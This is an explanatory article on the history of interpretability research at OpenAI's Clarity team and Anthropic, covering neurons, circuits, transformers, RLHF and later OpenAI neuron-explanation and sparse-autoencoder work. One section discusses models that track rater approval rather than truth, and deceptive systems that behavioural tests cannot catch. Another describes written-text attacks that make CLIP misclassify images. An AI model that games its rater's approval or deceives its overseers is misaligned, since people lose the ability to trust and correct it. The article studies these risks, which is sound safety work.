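# OpenAI's Clarity team, Anthropic and the reverse engineering of transformers

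## What interpretability and human feedback training are

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out what its weights compute. Chris Olah, one of the first researchers to pursue it systematically, led OpenAI's interpretability group, the Clarity team, which reverse-engineered networks that recognise images. He left OpenAI in December 2020 and then co-founded Anthropic, an AI company with a stated focus on safety. Similar work on language models, the systems behind chatbots, became a central research programme at Anthropic. The company also trained its assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that pushes a model towards outputs people are likely to prefer.

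Nobody writes the behaviour of these systems by hand, so RLHF shapes it by scoring a model's outputs, and interpretability examines how the model produces them.

### Neurons and weights

A neural network is a program that consists mostly of numbers. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and outputs one number, its activation. In the image networks that the Clarity team studied, a neuron outputs zero whenever the sum is negative. Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer takes in the red, green and blue values of the picture's pixels, each later layer takes in the outputs of the layer before it, and the last layer gives the answer, such as the probability that the picture shows a particular breed of dog.

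Engineers decide how many neurons a network has and how they connect, but they do not choose the weights. Training starts with random weights. Each step runs the network on an example, measures the error in the output, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After a very large number of steps, the network performs the task. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei repeats a saying of his Anthropic co-founder Olah, that such systems "are grown more than they are built".

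The developer of a network can read all of its weights and compute its output for any input by running it. The weights are in one sense a complete description of the network, but that description is no shorter than the network itself and gives no way to predict what the network will do on inputs nobody has run. Individual weights also mean little on their own. A single weight might show that activity in neuron 212 raises the activation of neuron 87, but this is uninformative until someone knows what those two neurons respond to.

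In a 2021 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah compared understanding a neural network to reading a computer program. Neurons are like the program's variables and weights are like its code, and a reader can't make sense of the code without knowing what the variables store. As evidence, he noted that researchers often inspect the weights of the first layer, where the inputs are known to be colours, but almost never inspect weights deeper in, where the inputs are the outputs of other neurons. Activations pose the same problem. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe them as rich in information about a model's computations but, as lists of raw numbers, "opaque to a human reader".

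All of this is harder with larger networks. InceptionV1, the image network the Clarity team concentrated on, has around 10,000 neurons. That is few enough for a group of people to go through one by one, according to Distill, an online journal that Olah helped to found. Large language models have billions of weights.

### Features and circuits

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) supplied most of the vocabulary researchers use to describe what they find inside a network. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a wheel. In the simplest case, one neuron corresponds to one feature, and its activation is high when the part of the picture it covers contains a wheel. More generally, a feature is a direction in activation space, meaning a particular weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. A circuit is a set of features, together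 with the weights that connect them, that carries out an identifiable computation.

In InceptionV1, for example, one neuron in the later half of the network responds to cars. It takes input from wheel detectors and window detectors in earlier layers, and its weights are highest for wheels at the bottom of the patch of image it covers and windows at the top. Suppose the weights from both detectors are 2 and the constant is −2.5. A photograph of a car activates the wheel detector at 0.9 and the window detector at 0.8, so the sum is 1.8 + 1.6 − 2.5 = 0.9 and the car neuron is active. A bicycle activates only the wheel detector, also at 0.9, so the sum is 1.8 − 2.5 = −0.7 and the car neuron outputs zero.

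Once the neurons have names, we can read the weights as a rule that wheels below and windows above are evidence for a car. We can test this rule by editing the weights, since Olah and colleagues point out that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what such edits change. In the invented example, setting the wheel weight to zero should stop the neuron from activating even when a car is in view, because 1.6 − 2.5 is negative. If the neuron still activated, the explanation would be wrong or incomplete.

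This example is easy to interpret because each neuron in it has a single meaning. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things, so a weight between two such neurons has no single interpretation.

### Transformers

Current language models use a design called the transformer, which differs from InceptionV1 in ways that matter for reverse engineering. The outline below follows *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

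A transformer first turns each token of the text (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer of the model then adds something to the vector. This running vector is called the residual stream. Because it is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers so far have added, a late layer can use what a much earlier one contributed.

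A transformer alternates between two kinds of layer. One kind, the attention layer, consists of several attention heads that run in parallel, and these heads are the only parts of the model that move information from one token to another. For the current token, a head computes how strongly to draw on each earlier token, then copies some information from those tokens into the current token's residual stream. In a passage about Marie Curie, a head working on the word "she" might copy information from "Curie". A head computes which tokens to draw on separately from what to copy, and researchers can study the two computations separately.

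An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each token separately. It contains neurons much like those described above, and typically has four times as many neurons as there are entries in the residual stream. GPT-3, a large language model OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers in which attention and MLP blocks alternate.

After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream of the final token into a probability for each token in its vocabulary that it comes next. To write a longer text, the surrounding software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again. A transformer with no layers could still learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", because that requires only the current token. Predictions that depend on earlier tokens require attention heads.

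The terms "feature" and "circuit" also apply to transformers. A feature can be a neuron or a group of neurons, but it can also be a direction in the residual stream. A circuit can run through attention heads, which have no counterpart in InceptionV1.

### Training with human feedback

A model trained only to predict the next token continues text, which does not necessarily make it useful. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, as a web page might. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains that predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Nobody has a formula for helpfulness to train on instead. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), people's preferences over model outputs are hard to define precisely,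 so developers use data about those preferences as a proxy.

Human feedback training relies on the fact that people can often recognise a good result they could not specify or produce. Christiano, Leike and colleagues tested it on Atari games and simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Their co-authors included Amodei and Tom Brown, both later at Anthropic. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip in each pair. With about an hour of this feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, for which the researchers saw no clear way to write a reward by hand.

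Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the procedure to GPT-3. They hired 40 contractors, had them write examples of good answers, and trained the model to imitate the examples. RLHF itself then took three steps.

1. Collect comparisons. The model generates several answers to the same prompt, and contractors rank them from best to worst. This dataset covered about 33,000 prompts.

2. Fit a reward model. A second network takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the reward. Training adjusts this network until its numbers predict the contractors' choices.

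3. Train against the reward model. The language model answers further prompts (about 31,000, with no human labels), the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable.

The link between rewards and choices in the second step is a standard formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. If answers A and B receive rewards r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

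$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards. Equal rewards give A a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives it about 73%, and a lead of 3 about 95%. Chess ratings work on the same principle.

Developers usually add a restraint to the third step, so that the model gains reward without drifting too far from the version it started from. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes this restraint in its definition of RLHF. The reward model has learned from a limited set of comparisons, so a high score for an answer very unlike the ones people compared may reflect an error in the reward model. Christiano and colleagues had already encountered this problem and found that collecting fresh comparisons during training kept their agents from exploiting such errors.

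The method worked well by its own measure. Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters (mostly weights). On tasks where the answer should stick to a supplied text, the trained models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than to human values more broadly.

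### What a score on outputs leaves out

The reward model receives a prompt and an answer, but no information about how the language model arrived at the answer. If two models give the same correct reply to a medical question, one through a computation that tracks what is true and the other through a computation that tracks what the person rating it will approve of, both replies get the same score. Training therefore does not favour one computation over the other. The restraint on drift does not distinguish them either, because it compares only the probabilities that the trained and original models assign to outputs.

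Training could still separate the two models on another prompt where their answers differ and the rater prefers the true one. That depends on such a prompt coming up and on the rater being able to tell which answer is true. If the rater holds a mistaken belief about the question, the model that tracks approval gets the higher reward.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Olah described this worry as a system that does the right thing for the wrong reasons, with an underlying algorithm aimed at getting reward rather than at helping. He said testing reduces the risk, but only for cases that the test data cover or that somebody thought to check. Deception is harder to test for, because a deceptive system's visible behaviour is misleading. Amodei compared using behavioural tests for deception to asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one, which may tell the questioner something but should not be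 relied on. The argument is that if training produced such systems, the reward would not reveal them. It does not establish how often training produces them.

Black-box methods use only a model's inputs, outputs and written reasoning, while white-box methods inspect its activations or weights. Lindsey (2026) makes this distinction for Anthropic's own monitoring in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Written reasoning, the working that many current models produce before their final answer, counts as black-box because it is also text that the model generates, and it may omit whatever determined the answer. The reward in RLHF is also a black-box measure. Interpretability is white-box and could in principle tell the two medical models apart, if someone can identify the relevant features and circuits among the raw numbers.

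### Timeline

- About 2014 to 2018: Olah works at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups.
- 2018: Olah begins trying to explain neurons in terms of their weights, the line of work that the Clarity team continues at OpenAI.
- March 10, 2020: The Clarity team publishes *Zoom In*.
- December 29, 2020: OpenAI (2020), in *Organizational update from OpenAI*, announces that Amodei is leaving and that he and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" are planning a new project. The announcement does not name Olah, who left the same month.
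- December 22, 2021: Anthropic publishes its first paper on transformer circuits, by Elhage and colleagues.
- December 3, 2026: Anthropic's interpretability team publishes the update on its priorities, by Lindsey.

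## Circuits found in image models at OpenAI, 2018 to 2021

In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) divided the Clarity team's task into two steps, first understanding all the neurons correctly and then understanding the weights that connect them. (CNNs, or convolutional neural networks, are the family of image networks that includes InceptionV1.) The neurons come first because a weight means little until we know what the neurons it connects detect. The team's main tool for understanding neurons was a technique Olah had worked on at Google before joining OpenAI.

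### Feature visualization

Feature visualization produces a picture of what most activates a chosen neuron. It keeps the network's weights fixed and changes the image, the reverse of what happens in training. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes the procedure.

1. Fill an image with random noise.

2. Run the network on the image and record the neuron's activation.

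3. Calculate, for every pixel value, how much the activation would rise if that value rose slightly. This list of slopes is the gradient.

4. Shift every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the activation, and return to step 2.

If x is the image, a(x) the neuron's activation and η a small step size, each round computes

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta \, \nabla_x a(x_t)$$

Most of the pictures in the 2017 article took 2,560 rounds.

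This plain version works poorly because the image fills with fine, meaningless patterns that excite the neuron strongly but never occur in photographs. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert did not fully understand why these patterns appear. Part of the cause seems to be that some layers skip or merge neighbouring pixels, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

The remedy is regularization, an added constraint that keeps the image closer to natural ones. One approach blurs the image at each step or penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, which suppresses noise but also real edges. Another shifts, rotates and rescales the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive small movements build up. The 2017 article used this approach, with shifts of up to 16 pixels and rotations of up to 5 degrees. A third restricts the search with a separate model of what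 real images look like. This gives the most realistic pictures but makes it hard to tell which parts come from the network under study and which from the other model.

Everything in the optimised image is there because it raised the neuron's activation, whereas a photograph that activates the neuron can also contain irrelevant features. One InceptionV1 neuron, for example, responded to photographs of dogs' heads. From the photographs alone, Olah could not rule out that it detected snouts, or a type of fur found only on heads. The optimised image contained a snout, eyes and fur in roughly the right arrangement, which suggested that the neuron detected the whole head.

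Optimised images can mislead too, because each shows a single extreme case. The image for another neuron looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then generated several images at once, with an extra term that pushed them to differ, and some had no eyes. The neuron seemed to respond mostly to fur texture. Photographs from the training data that activated the neuron supported this, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture close to dog fur. The team therefore routinely used visualisations to establish what causes a neuron to activate, and dataset examples to check how it behaves on real images.

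A visualization covers one neuron or one chosen combination of neurons. In 2019, Shan Carter and colleagues introduced activation atlases, which give an overview of a layer. To make an atlas, they recorded the layer's activations on a very large set of images, placed similar patterns of activation near each other on a flat map, averaged the patterns within each cell of a grid, and drew a visualization of each average. An atlas shows what a layer distinguishes, but not how the weights compute it. OpenAI also ran a public website, Microscope, where anyone could look up the visualizations and dataset examples for individual neurons and check the team's interpretations.

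### The three claims of *Zoom In*

*Zoom In* opened a series of short articles in Distill, the Circuits thread, about InceptionV1. It made three claims.

- Features are the basic units of neural networks, and people can study and understand them rigorously.
- Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand.
- Similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks. The article calls this universality.

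Olah and colleagues called these claims deliberately speculative. They took the format from Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of them, but the third was badly wrong.

Even the claim about features was controversial. Some researchers thought it obvious that networks contain neurons with clear meanings. Others argued that networks rely mostly on texture, local structure or patterns people cannot see, and that people had misread the neurons that seemed meaningful. Olah told 80,000 Hours that a colleague he respected had once called all interpretability research "bullshit". He wanted at least a few results that were objectively correct, even if they covered only a tiny part of a network, so the team put a lot of effort into a handful of neurons that detect curves.

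### Curve detectors

Layer 3b of InceptionV1 has ten neurons that respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, each tuned to a different orientation. The network learned to detect curves although it was trained only to classify whole photographs.

Curves made a good test case because they are slightly more complex than edges, which almost everyone agreed networks detect, and much simpler than ears or cars, whose detection was disputed. They are also easy to draw by computer. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) set out to show that curves themselves cause these neurons to activate, that the neurons respond to curves of many sizes and appearances, that they have no unrelated second function, and that together they cover all orientations.

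Feature visualization gave evidence about the cause, because it produced curves every time, even with the extra term that pushes images to differ. If a neuron had responded equally to curves and to something else, some of those runs should have produced the other thing.

Visualizations reveal little about weaker activations, so the team examined one of the ten neurons, number 379, across the dataset and found it active in 11% of cases. Nick Cammarata sorted over 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves more than 45 degrees off the neuron's orientation, and images with no curve. The groups separated cleanly by activation. Clear curves produced the highest values and flatter or interrupted ones lower values, while curves facing the wrong way pushed the neuron's sum furthest below zero.

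Most of the neuron's activations are weak, however. When the team weighted each activation by its size and frequency, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's total output. Cammarata and colleagues attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. To check this, they multiplied the activation of each neuron in the previous layer by its weight, which gives its exact contribution to the curve neuron's input. Pictures of these contributions gave some support to their explanation, revealing faint curves in many images that Cammarata had labelled as having none. This is still the weakest part of the case, and the neuron could have a second function that it rarely performs.

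The team used computer drawings to test the detectors under tighter control. Simple drawn curves raised activations to as much as 24 standard deviations above the dataset average, and changes of colour or brightness made little difference. Sharp angles had a weaker effect, mostly when one side lined up with the preferred curve, and the response grew as the team rounded the corner into an arc. The drawings also exposed a flaw in the detectors, whose activations could shift by several standard deviations after changes in orientation or curvature too small for a person to notice.

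To check that the ten neurons form a family, the team rotated images that activated one of them. As that neuron's activation fell, the next one's rose. The coverage had gaps at some angles, partly filled by neurons that respond to two orientations at once. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later identified curve-detecting features in the gaps.

### Reading the curve circuit and rewriting it by hand

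All of this evidence concerns what the neurons respond to, while the weights show how they detect it. InceptionV1 applies the same neuron at every position in the picture, so the connection between two neurons is a small grid with one weight for each relative position. For the curve detectors, this grid is five by five.

The main inputs to the curve detectors are line detectors and simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. When a simpler detector has a similar orientation, the positive weights in the grid form a curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. A full curve detector therefore adds up evidence for short pieces of curve at each point where its own curve should pass. Simpler detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights at those points. In the next layer, the curve detectors feed into neurons for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, as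 one would expect of curve detectors.

The grids for different orientations are also rotated copies of one another, a pattern the team called equivariance. A researcher who understands the circuit for one orientation therefore largely understands the circuits for the others.

The most demanding test was to rebuild the circuit. Olah and his colleagues wrote a small Python program that filled in the weights of an empty network according to their explanation, without any training. The rebuilt circuit had hundreds of neurons over five layers and ended in curve detectors. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared the handmade neurons with the originals on drawn curves and found that they responded similarly across a range of sizes and orientations.

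Working detectors built from the explanation are much stronger evidence for it than a plausible description of the weights, because they would have failed if the explanation had left out an essential step. They show that the algorithm the team described is enough to detect curves, but not that the original network does nothing else. Olah and colleagues acknowledged many smaller weights whose role they did not understand.

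The team expected to spend a week on the curve family but spent months. But Cammarata and colleagues said they had understood the basics at first glance, and that a visualization and a set of photographs are usually enough to identify a neuron's main function. By mid-2020 the team had gone through thousands of neurons more quickly. Of the roughly 10,000 neurons in InceptionV1, Olah counted about 3,000 that the team understood quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers.

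### Circuits for cars and dogs

Higher-level circuits are harder to test with drawings, but their weights can be easier to read. The grids of weights for the car detector in layer 4c directly show its preference for wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. The neuron therefore responds to the arrangement of car parts as well as their presence, so a picture with the wheels above the windows would excite it less.

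The circuit for dogs' heads spans four layers and surprised the team more. InceptionV1 has to tell apart around a hundred breeds of dog, and it has one pathway for heads facing left and another for heads facing right. At each stage, activity in one pathway reduces activity in the other. Later neurons combine the two and respond to a head facing either way. The model could instead have recognised heads by detecting eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement.

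Olah reported a test of this explanation. When the team removed the neuron for a right-facing head and neck, the network misclassified animals that faced right, which is direct evidence that the network uses the pathway for classification.

High-low frequency detectors show that researchers can find concepts they didn't already have in mind. These detectors respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smoothness on the other, as at the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. Olah had never heard anyone predict them. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports that they also respond to changes in detail where there is no boundary, so they aren't simply boundary detectors.

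### Universality

The third claim affects how much work the whole project requires. If the same features recur across networks, researchers could build a catalogue that applies to many of them. Otherwise, they would have to start again with each new network.

The team found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a ResNet, four image networks with different designs. It also found some of the same low-level features in networks that were trained on photographs of buildings and scenes and had no categories for cats or dogs. Neuroscientists have reported curve-detecting neurons in animals.

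Olah and colleagues called this evidence anecdotal. It covered only a few features from early layers, where networks are most likely to be similar. Olah said in 2021 that features differ more between networks in later layers. Two neurons can also have very similar activations without being the same feature. For example, a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would often be active on the same photographs. To establish universality, researchers would need to characterise features in several networks as carefully as the curve detectors, then compare the weights between those features across networks. Olah spoke more confidently in the 80,000 Hours interview, saying that networks with different designs learn the same weights between the same neurons, but the evidence in *Zoom In* does not establish this as a general rule.

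### Multimodal neurons in CLIP

The team's last major study of the period applied the same tools to CLIP, a newer kind of model that OpenAI announced in early 2021. OpenAI had trained CLIP to match images with their captions instead of sorting them into a fixed list of categories. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) presented the findings on March 4, 2021, after Olah had left the company.

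CLIP's early layers contained many features the team knew from other networks, but its last layers looked unfamiliar. One neuron responded to photographs of spiders and of people in Spider-Man costumes, to comic-book drawings of the character, and to an image of the written word "spider". For comparison, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* describes an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of them. The closest precedent was a neuron that researchers recording from human patients had found in 2005, which responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to sketches of her and to her written name.

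Other CLIP neurons responded to emotions, religions, seasons, art styles and famous people. About 5% of the last layer related to geography, which Olah said he would never have guessed. He took this as a warning against searching networks only for things one expects to find.

Because the neurons responded to writing, text in an image could make CLIP misclassify it. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Multimodal neurons*, describes a neuron that responded both to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". Adding dollar signs to a photograph of a dog made CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank. When the researchers stuck a handwritten note reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod.

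Olah thought the flaw itself might be fairly easy to fix. To him, the finding was significant because an interpretation of a model's internals had led to a specific prediction about its behaviour, which gave researchers some protection against fooling themselves. The neuron study deserves only part of the credit, though. According to the contribution statement by Goh and colleagues, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to notice that it was learning to read, and he proposed studying attacks with written text.

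The study also found associations that nobody had set out to test for. A neuron for the Middle East was associated with terrorism, one for immigration responded to Latin America, and another was active for both dark-skinned people and gorillas. OpenAI warned that such associations would probably remain in systems built on CLIP. Finding these associations was perhaps the clearest practical benefit of the image-model work, since it revealed risks while OpenAI was still deciding whether to release the larger versions of CLIP. When asked in 2021 whether interpretability had made any system better or more reliable, Olah said he knew of cases where it had caught concerns but none yet where that had led to a fix.

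### The objection from scale

The main objection to the circuits approach was that it could not keep up with the size of new models. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Olah called this a reasonable concern and the approach's main downside. He estimated that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, 3.5 million times as many as that circuit.

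The most direct of his several replies was that larger models may be easier to understand per neuron. Weak models often mix things together because they lack the capacity to represent them properly, and he thought features tend to become crisper as models improve. His best evidence was research by Jacob Hilton, who found that features became more interpretable when he trained models on more varied data. This finding is related to the claim about size but doesn't test it.

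Recurring patterns in circuits, which the team called motifs, could also reduce the work. One of them, equivariance, had simplified the curve circuits by a factor of 50. Olah found it encouraging that a single idea could save more than an order of magnitude, though a further saving of that size would still leave GPT-3 some 70,000 times too large. It was also unclear how much of the saving would carry over to language, because images contain the same shapes at every angle and text has no obvious equivalent of rotation.

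Olah put more weight on larger structures. Neurons with related functions often cluster together, and he compared these clusters to tissues in the body. No reliable map of them existed in 2021, but with one, a researcher could find the part of a model involved in social reasoning, check it closely for signs of manipulation, and spend little time on the part that recognises fruit. Detailed work on circuits would then serve mainly as a foundation for verifying claims about the larger structures.

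If the stakes were high enough, society could also pay for more labour, and Olah did not think it crazy to have 1,000 people systematically auditing models. He regarded automating the analysis with other AI systems as a good fallback, but he was wary of it because it would combine immature ideas from alignment research with immature ideas about circuits, and either could fail.

Neuroscience gave a similar reason for doubt, since that far larger field has worked for decades without explaining the brain. Olah answered that researchers can record every neuron in an artificial network on any input and read every weight. Vision networks also reuse each neuron across the whole image, which can leave about 10,000 times fewer distinct neurons to study than in a comparable biological network.

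These are good reasons to think the problem was easier than neuroscience, but they were arguments about future research, not results. *Transparency and AGI safety*, an outside review of the Clarity team's programme, argued that if people could read from a network's weights everything it had learned, they could discard a model before it acquired a dangerous ability. It also judged that the field was nowhere near being able to do this. Olah himself judged in 2020 that no one fully understood any non-trivial neural network.

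### Neurons the team could not explain

It was not clear that more staff would have solved the other problem, polysemantic neurons. The best-known example, neuron 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Visualizations of the neuron show whiskers, furry legs and car bonnets separately, rather than a property they might share, such as a shiny rounded shape. *Feature Visualization* had already described this neuron in 2017 and suggested that neurons might not be the right units for understanding networks.

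If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships, and the weight alone doesn't show which of them matter. Olah and colleagues called this a major challenge for their programme. They hoped either to "unfold" a network into one where each neuron has a single meaning, or to train networks that never develop neurons with several meanings.

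The car circuit gave them a hint about the cause. InceptionV1 builds a clean car detector in layer 4c, then sends the car signal to several neurons in the next layer that seem mainly to detect dogs, rather than building another clean car detector there. Olah and colleagues named this superposition and proposed that it lets a network store more features than it has neurons. But in 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and Olah had misread the example.

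In 2020 the team did not know how common polysemantic neurons were, or how to detect them without a person inspecting each neuron. Olah also suggested that networks might contain features nobody had noticed because each was only ever a small part of many neurons.

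## Who left for Anthropic, who stayed, and what OpenAI did next

Olah was the only member of the Clarity team who moved to Anthropic, although the team's research programme continued there. By mid-2020 the team consisted of Olah, Nick Cammarata, Gabriel Goh, Michael Petrov and Ludwig Schubert. Shan Carter, the sixth author of *Zoom In*, was by then a collaborator at another organisation. When Elhage and colleagues published Anthropic's first transformer paper in December 2021, Olah was the only one of those six among its 25 authors.

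The paper's author list is unusually inclusive, though it is not a full staff list. It includes people who managed the computing cluster and people who tested explanations by reading them, so a Clarity researcher working at Anthropic would probably have been on it. Goh and Cammarata are instead thanked in the acknowledgements, along with Chelsea Voss, another OpenAI researcher who had worked on circuits.

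### The departures of December 2020

Olah left OpenAI in December 2020. In the introduction to its 2021 interview with him, 80,000 Hours described Anthropic as a new lab "focussed on large models and safety" that he and some colleagues had moved on to help start, but this doesn't explain why he left. Amodei gave his own reasons for leaving in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He said it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision of how to build AI, and better to leave with people he trusted and pursue his own.

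Most of the people who left with them had not worked on interpretability. About half of the 25 authors came from OpenAI around that time, including Tom Brown, who had led the engineering of GPT-3, and Jack Clark, who had been OpenAI's policy director. OpenAI's main alignment team, which worked on human feedback, had seven members at the end of 2020. None of them went to Anthropic, and four were still at OpenAI in 2022. Amodei had contributed to that team's research, though, and had led safety work at OpenAI before he became its vice president of research.

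Anthropic therefore started with one leading interpretability researcher and several people who knew how to train very large language models. Elhage and colleagues wrote that having models to study, including large ones, made all their interpretability research possible, and most of Anthropic's technical staff had helped build the systems that trained those models.

### The newcomers

Nelson Elhage, Neel Nanda and Catherine Olsson, none of whom had been on the Clarity team, did much of the first research with Olah. The four developed their account of transformers through conversations and experiments over about a year.

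Elhage found evidence that some neurons clear old information out of the residual stream, which led the group to think of the stream as a communication channel between layers. He also created the small models that the paper analyses and built Garcon, a software library that gives researchers access to the activations and weights of models of any size. Olsson characterised dozens of neurons and attention heads. Nanda improved the group's understanding of how attention heads combine, and analysed the small models with Olah.

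Olah developed the basic ideas, discovered induction heads, drafted the article and led the project. The project's continuity with the Clarity team therefore depended heavily on him, although the newcomers could also read the team's published articles and use its open-source tools.

Carter eventually joined Anthropic. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of short research notes from that April, includes a hiring notice that Carter wrote with Olah and three others. The interpretability team then had 17 members, ten of whom Anthropic had hired during 2023. The notice gave an estimate of perhaps 50 full-time jobs in mechanistic interpretability worldwide, which would mean Anthropic employed about a third of the field.

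### What remained at OpenAI

The rest of the team kept publishing for a few months. Several articles in the Circuits thread and the study of CLIP came out in early 2021. After that, most interpretability research at OpenAI stopped. Several of Olah's former colleagues were still at the company in 2022, but most were working on other things.

This makes OpenAI a useful but imperfect comparison. It kept most of the people who had done the image-model work, and its language models were at least as large as Anthropic's. But it lost the team's leader, Olah, and produced little research of this kind for about two years. That may be because the programme depended on Olah, or because OpenAI's management put its researchers on other projects.

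### Using GPT-4 to explain GPT-2's neurons

OpenAI returned to the subject in 2023 with a project started by Cammarata, who had been on the Clarity team. The project aimed to automate the slowest part of the team's method, which was working out what each neuron responds to. It studied GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model with 307,200 neurons in its MLP layers, about 30 times as many as InceptionV1 has in total.

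Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, including Goh, described the procedure in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023). It has three steps.

1. Explain. The researchers show GPT-4 passages of text that strongly activate a neuron, with the neuron's activation on each token. GPT-4 writes a short description of what the neuron seems to respond to.

2. Simulate. GPT-4 receives only this description and some other passages, and predicts the neuron's activation on every token.

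3. Score. A program compares the predicted activations with the real ones.

Suppose the description is "words to do with baking". In the second step GPT-4 should predict a high activation on "flour" and a low one on "taxes". If the real neuron is also active on "taxes", the prediction misses this and the score falls. The score is the correlation between the simulated activations s and the real activations a:

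$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(s, a)}{\sigma_s \, \sigma_a}$$

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the neuron, and a score of 0 means they have no linear relation to it. The square of the score is the share of the neuron's variation that the description accounts for, so a score of 0.7 corresponds to about half the variation and 0.8 to about 64%.

This solved a problem with the earlier work, in which a person could look at a few examples and write a description that sounded convincing but was wrong. The Clarity team had spent months ruling out such errors for ten curve detectors. The simulation test takes no human time, and it gives low scores to descriptions too vague to predict anything.

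The results were poor. Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 raised the share to 1.7%, which Cammarata later called the project's most generous measure. Half of the test passages used for that figure were ones that strongly activated the neuron. On randomly chosen text, only about 0.2% of neurons reached 0.7.

A neuron could score low because it has no short description, because GPT-4 failed to find the right one, or because GPT-4 found it but then simulated the neuron badly. Descriptions written by human contractors also scored poorly, so a weak explainer was not the whole problem. But these were tested with the same simulator, which could still have been at fault. Cammarata now thinks that inadequate tools and older models were largely responsible, and that most neurons in current language models are understandable.

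The method also covers only half of what the Clarity team set out to do. It describes when a neuron is active, but not how the weights produce that activity or how later layers use it. A neuron with a perfect score would still need the kind of analysis the team did on the curve circuit.

### Features from GPT-4

Better descriptions of single neurons will not help much if neurons are the wrong units. OpenAI later tried both remedies that *Zoom In* had proposed: separating the features mixed together in a trained network's neurons, and training a network whose neurons never mix them.

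The first attempt used sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features chosen from a very long list. Training has to keep the rewritten activations close to the originals while using few features. In early 2024, Anthropic balanced these two aims by penalizing the total strength of the active features, but the penalty also makes every active feature somewhat weaker than it should be.

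Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, again including Goh, replaced the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). Their SAE computes a strength for every feature, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. Researchers can then choose that number directly instead of adjusting a penalty and seeing how many features remain active.

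They used this method to train an SAE with 16 million features on the activations of GPT-4, a far larger and more capable model than GPT-2, which OpenAI had studied the year before. Some features had recognisable meanings, such as human imperfection or rising prices, but many others were hard to interpret.

The researchers also measured how much the features left out. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's predictions worsened to about the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. An auditor who reads only the features would miss whatever accounts for that difference, and it might not be harmless.

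Another OpenAI safety leader, Jan Leike, resigned and joined Anthropic in May 2024, a month before this work appeared. He had led alignment research at OpenAI and co-wrote both the 2023 and 2024 papers. He wrote publicly that he left because safety had taken second place to products and his team had struggled to get computing power.

### Models trained to have simple circuits

In its second attempt, OpenAI changed how it trained the models. *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, published on November 13, 2025, presented small language models in which nearly all the weights are zero. In an ordinary transformer, each neuron connects to every entry of the residual stream, so even a simple computation can spread over thousands of weights. After each training step, the researchers kept only the largest weights and set the others to zero, which forced the model to use few connections.

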